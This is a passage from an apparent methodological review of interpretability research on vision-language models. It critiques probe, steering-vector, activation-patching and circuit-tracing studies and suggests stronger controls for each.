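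*How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) compared probe accuracy on examples that depend on the image with accuracy on examples that don't. For "verify" operations, the accuracies were 1.00 and 0.66, so the probe probably used visual information. For "filter" they were 0.82 and 0.78, which the paper classifies as an artefact of the text. For "query" they were 1.00 and 0.94, which it calls marginal. However, when the second accuracy is 0.94, the first can be at most 0.06 higher, so a harder test is needed to settle that case.

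Researchers should try as many combinations of layer and strength for each random direction as they do for the real steering vector. If they try 50 for the real vector, they should try 50 for each random one. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) pairs its interventions with random components and also checks the norm, or length, of the residual-stream vectors. An intervention that makes these vectors much longer may disrupt the model regardless of its direction.

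### Redrawing five legs and counting them

Li and colleagues used image reconstructions to test whether models make errors on altered pictures because the visual evidence is lost before they form an answer, or because they fail to use evidence that is available.

Two annotators counted the legs in the redrawn animals and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The object outlines in the redrawn pictures also overlapped more with those in the altered originals than with those in the ordinary versions (0.94 versus 0.83 for Gemma-4).

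Li and colleagues conclude that the failures come from how models use visual evidence. The reconstructions show convincingly that the layout of the picture survives, but preserving every leg doesn't require counting them. The models may have failed to turn the layout into a number, which is a different problem from preferring stored knowledge to the picture. Asking them to count similar parts on unfamiliar objects, for which they have no expected number, would help distinguish the two. If they failed there too, stored knowledge couldn't be the main cause.

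### Answers without visual support

The blank-image and text-only controls show when a model can answer without a picture. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect from activations whether a model that has the picture is answering without using it.

They ran each question with and without its image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response a mirage. If, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer, they labelled its response with the image a non-mirage. They excluded ambiguous cases.

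To make the two classes similar in wording, they had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each question four times. Sometimes one wording produced a mirage and another did not, which gave a pair with the same picture and nearly the same question. They trained probes on such pairs from Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. For comparison, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the words of the response. The table gives accuracy in per cent for probes on the residual stream.

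| Benchmark and model | Linear probe | Words only | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, Ovis | 75.0 | 61.9 | 97.4 |
| VQA-RAD, Qwen | 72.0 | 59.1 | 96.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, Ovis | 65.0 | 57.7 | 90.8 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen | 57.8 | 54.8 | 79.4 |
| MedXpertQA, Ovis | 68.0 | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| MedXpertQA, Qwen | 57.2 | 45.5 | 76.2 |

The last column is the least informative, although its results look the most impressive. The probe's input is the activations with the image minus those without it, and its label depends on what the model did without the image. The probe may succeed by detecting signs of a refusal in the run without the image.

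The ordinary linear probe avoids this problem. It clearly outperforms a Naive Bayes classifier that uses only the words on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, but its advantage is very small in two of the other comparisons. Ben-Levi and colleagues say the comparison rules out surface wording as the explanation, but Naive Bayes ignores word order and most of what makes a sentence sound confident or evasive. A stronger control would be to run the same questions and responses through a text-only language model and train a probe on its activations.

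Each attention-head score is the best test accuracy over all heads and layers, so these scores need a shuffled-label control. The vision encoder and the projection showed no signal. For the paired examples, this is inevitable in models whose encoder doesn't receive the question, because both questions in a pair come with the same picture.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages have two mechanisms. With textual biases, the model answers from the wording and ignores the picture. With spurious images, it forms a false visual representation and answers from that. They measured how much the wording helps with an index:

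PHI = log p(right answer | question) − log p(right answer | "What is the answer?")

A positive value means the question's text makes the right answer more likely. In Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that led to mirages as requiring the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The researchers suggest that mirages on VQA-RAD mostly involve spurious images, while the other two benchmarks mix both mechanisms, which makes them harder for a single probe.

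These results show that the benchmarks differ, but they provide little evidence about false images inside the model. A model could also guess "no" to a question about a fracture because "no" is usually right. When the team trained separate probes for questions that did and didn't seem to need the image, accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%, so the split didn't reveal two clear mechanisms. They present the account as a hypothesis and call for interventions to test it.

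One such test would subtract the probe's direction from the activations while giving the model a different X-ray. If the direction marks answers that don't depend on the image, removing it should make the answers match the new X-ray more often. Subtracting a random direction of the same size should not have this effect.

### When a spatial direction reaches the answer

Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, tested directly whether readable spatial information affects answers. They asked ten VLMs which quarter of a photograph contains an object, with options A to D. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the words naming the object, separately for objects in each quarter. To push an answer from the top left to the bottom right, they changed the activation h at those words:

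h ← h + α · (average for bottom right − average for top left)

They calculated the averages from questions other than the one they patched. They then measured how often the patch produced the intended answer and subtracted the rate for random directions of the same length. A score of 0.156 means the spatial direction produced the intended answer 15.6 percentage points more often than random directions did.

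On questions from RefCOCO, a set of photographs with descriptions of objects in them, patching did almost nothing in the earliest layers. The effect peaked between layers 12 and 32, depending on the model. Wang and Xu conclude that a model can encode a location many layers before that information influences the answer. The evidence for a long delay is weaker than it sounds, because they relied on earlier work for how readable the location was in each layer and didn't measure it themselves. On GQA, all four models with a complete layer-by-layer table already showed effects of about 0.08 at layer 4.

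The effect also depends on the strength of the patch, α. With α = 1, the patch moves an activation by exactly the average difference between two locations. Wang and Xu used α = 5 for their main results. The table shows the effect at different strengths.

| Model | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
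| InternVL3-8B | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.053 | 0.144 | 0.333 | 0.308 |

Patching in a difference of the size that occurs naturally changed very few answers. The model may still use the direction, because the image tokens and other words also carry the location and the patch doesn't change them. But the main results show the effect of a much larger change, so they don't establish how much the model normally relies on this direction at the object's name.

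Two further controls support the claim that the effect is specific. Steering along the wrong spatial axis gave effects between −0.018 and +0.031, and adding the correct direction at an unrelated word gave effects between −0.017 and +0.006.

For the blank-image control, Wang and Xu replaced the photograph with a uniform grey canvas and applied the patch again. The effects of +0.156 in Qwen and +0.168 in LLaVA fell to within about 0.04 of zero. The average increase in the intended letter's logit also fell, from 1.25 and 0.86 to within about 0.1 of zero. The patch barely moved the scores, so a strong default answer on grey images can't explain the smaller effects.

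This control rules out a simple textual explanation. RefCOCO descriptions often contain words such as "left", so the averages might have captured those words instead of the object's location in the picture. If the direction had worked like the word "left", it should also have shifted the answer on a grey canvas.

The control doesn't show exactly what the direction represents. For example, the direction might affect which part of the image a later attention head attends to, and a grey canvas contains no object to attend to. Repeating the patch on a photograph that lacks the object would be a more specific test.

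The sample was also small, with 80 questions (20 per quarter) in only two of the ten models. Scaling up the uncertainty from the larger runs gives a margin of error of roughly ±0.05, so the results show that the effect dropped considerably, but not that it disappeared.

### Reading the answer too early

Wang and Xu also report that asking a model to think step by step blocks the effect of the spatial direction. The effect at the object's name fell below 0.01 in eight of the ten models. But they measured the scores for A to D at the first token of the reply, and a model that reasons first usually doesn't begin its reply with an answer letter.

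They therefore checked three models again just before the letter appeared. The table compares the effects at layer 16.

| Model | Letter only | Step by step, first token | Step by step, just before the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.011 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.168 | 0.002 | 0.125 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.236 | 0.000 | −0.005 |

The direction seems to work in Qwen and fail in LLaVA at the first token, but the pattern reverses just before the letter. Wang and Xu emphasise that the intended letter's logit rose in all three models at this later point, so the spatial signal had not disappeared. The table also shows that their classification of models depends heavily on when they measure the effect.

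The effect returned in all ten models when the prompt included an instruction to look at the object first. Wang and Xu attribute this to visual grounding, but these prompts also included an instruction to answer with only the letter, which the step-by-step prompt lacked. The effect may have returned because the models answered sooner. Adding "then answer with only the letter" to the step-by-step prompt would separate the two explanations.

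### Tracing a picture of Mars

The spatial directions come from categories that the researchers chose in advance. Circuit tracing instead looks for the features that contribute to a particular answer. Yang and colleagues did this in Gemma-3-4B with transcoders, their substitutes for the MLP layers. Each transcoder calculates its features and its output as follows:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

output ≈ W₂z + b₂

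Here x is the layer's input and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. There are 64 times as many features as x has entries, but the transcoder keeps only the 48 strongest and sets the rest to zero. Each active feature adds its own fixed vector to the output. This lets researchers calculate how much one feature contributes to another:

contribution = activation of the earlier feature × its weight on the later one

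The calculation holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt, so it can show what information moved from an image token to the last token, but not why the model attended to that image token.

In one example, the model received a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". General planet features activated increasingly specific ones, which then activated a feature that represents both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. That feature contributed most to the answer. Features for rockets and space shuttles also became active, although the picture showed neither.

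To validate the circuit, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated features they had found by tracing a picture of Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. The chosen features were therefore sufficient to redirect the answer in the network with transcoders, but the original Gemma may not depend on them in the same way.

The Earth features could also represent the planet's name and not its appearance. One test would be to ask "What color is this planet?" after the same swap. A change from red to blue would suggest that the features represent more than the name, but the model might infer the color from the name. Asking about details specific to the Earth photograph, such as where the clouds are, would avoid that problem. Another control would be to activate random features equally strongly.

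Feature names also need checking. Yang and colleagues looked for the images and texts that activated each feature most, and adding 30 pictures of sea otters made the features in a sea-otter circuit easier to interpret. But if sea otters dominate a feature's examples, it could seem specific to them even if it responds to any wet brown animal. Testing the feature on seals and beavers, including animals not used to name it, would show whether it is specific to sea otters.

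The same problem arises when a feature is missing. In the six-fingered hand example, Yang and colleagues found no feature for "six" and suspect that the encoder may not represent the sixth finger strongly enough. The transcoders may instead have failed to isolate such a feature. A probe trained to distinguish five-fingered from six-fingered hands, and tested on hands not used in training, could show whether the information was present.

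### Steering vision with vectors from text

A steering vector can raise a model's score without further training. A post titled *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports gains of 15.8% on a spatial task and 34.2% on a counting task. The post is based on a paper of the same title by Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025).

They took the vectors from the text-only language models that the VLMs were built on. For counting, they used sentences such as "There are three apples" and calculated

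v = average activation at number words − average activation at the other words

For spatial relations, they used words such as "on". They called this method mean shift, and also tried vectors from linear probes and from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features. They added each vector to the VLM's activations at the image tokens, the text tokens or both.

In one demonstration, they showed PaliGemma2-10B a yellow-orange picture and added a vector for "red" to the image tokens at layer 20. As they strengthened the vector, the most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The post describes this as a change in how the model sees, but a vector that raises the scores of words related to "red" could produce the same sequence. Adding the vector to a grey picture would help distinguish the two explanations, because an answer of "orange" there couldn't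 come from mixing red with yellow.

For the main tests, they chose the layer and strength that worked best on 500–600 training questions from CV-Bench and evaluated them on 150 others. The table gives the per cent accuracy with the mean-shift vectors.

| Model | Relations: no vector | On text tokens | On image tokens | Counting: no vector | On text tokens | On image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
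| PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

The largest gain on relations was 7.3 percentage points, or 11 more correct answers out of 150. The counting gains were only one to four answers, so they are weak evidence on their own. For relations, steering the text tokens worked better than steering the image tokens in all three models. The vector may therefore help the model use the image while processing the question, but it may also change which relation words the model tends to output.

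The two headline results come from other datasets. For these, the researchers kept the steering layer and strength they had chosen on CV-Bench and used a small validation set only to choose which tokens to steer. The 15.8-point gain was on What'sUp-A, which has photographs of household objects on, under, or to the left or right of each other. Idefics3 improved from 59.8% to 94.0% on counting questions from CLEVR.

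An improvement from 59.8% to 94.0% is far too large to be chance, and a preference for one particular number couldn't produce it if the correct counts vary. A more serious alternative is that the vector offsets a systematic error. If the model usually answered one too low, for example, a vector that raised every answer could correct many of them without improving the model's perception. The vector could also improve accuracy mainly by changing the format of the replies. A table of correct counts against the model's answers, before and after steering, would show either pattern.

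The only baseline the post describes is prompting, which raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point on the additional datasets, compared with 7.6 points for mean shift. Testing random vectors of the same length, with a separate search for their best layer and strength, would show how much of the gain requires a vector related to the task.

The researchers could also swap the two vectors and use the spatial one for counting. If it worked equally well, it would probably be affecting something general, such as attention to the question. Finally, they could pair each question with a mismatched image and score the answers against that image. A vector that improves use of the image should make the answers match the new image more often, while one that only changes answer habits should favour the same answers for both images.

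### Removing text from image embeddings

*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) takes the opposite approach and removes a text-aligned subspace from the image embeddings. A subspace is a set of directions, and removing it works like removing the text-reading directions described earlier.

Removing the text-aligned directions could help if they carry expectations from language that compete with the image. But they could also carry useful visual information, since an image token that represents "strawberry" in a form the language model can use would probably overlap with text representations. Removing them might then weaken recognition and make the model more cautious.

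On a hallucination test, that caution could look like better vision unless researchers reported accuracy separately for present and absent objects. The most useful controls would be to remove a random subspace with as many dimensions as the text-aligned one, and a second subspace that accounts for as much of the variation in the embeddings. If false claims fell only when the text-aligned subspace was removed, and the model still recognised the objects that were present, better use of the image would be the more likely explanation.
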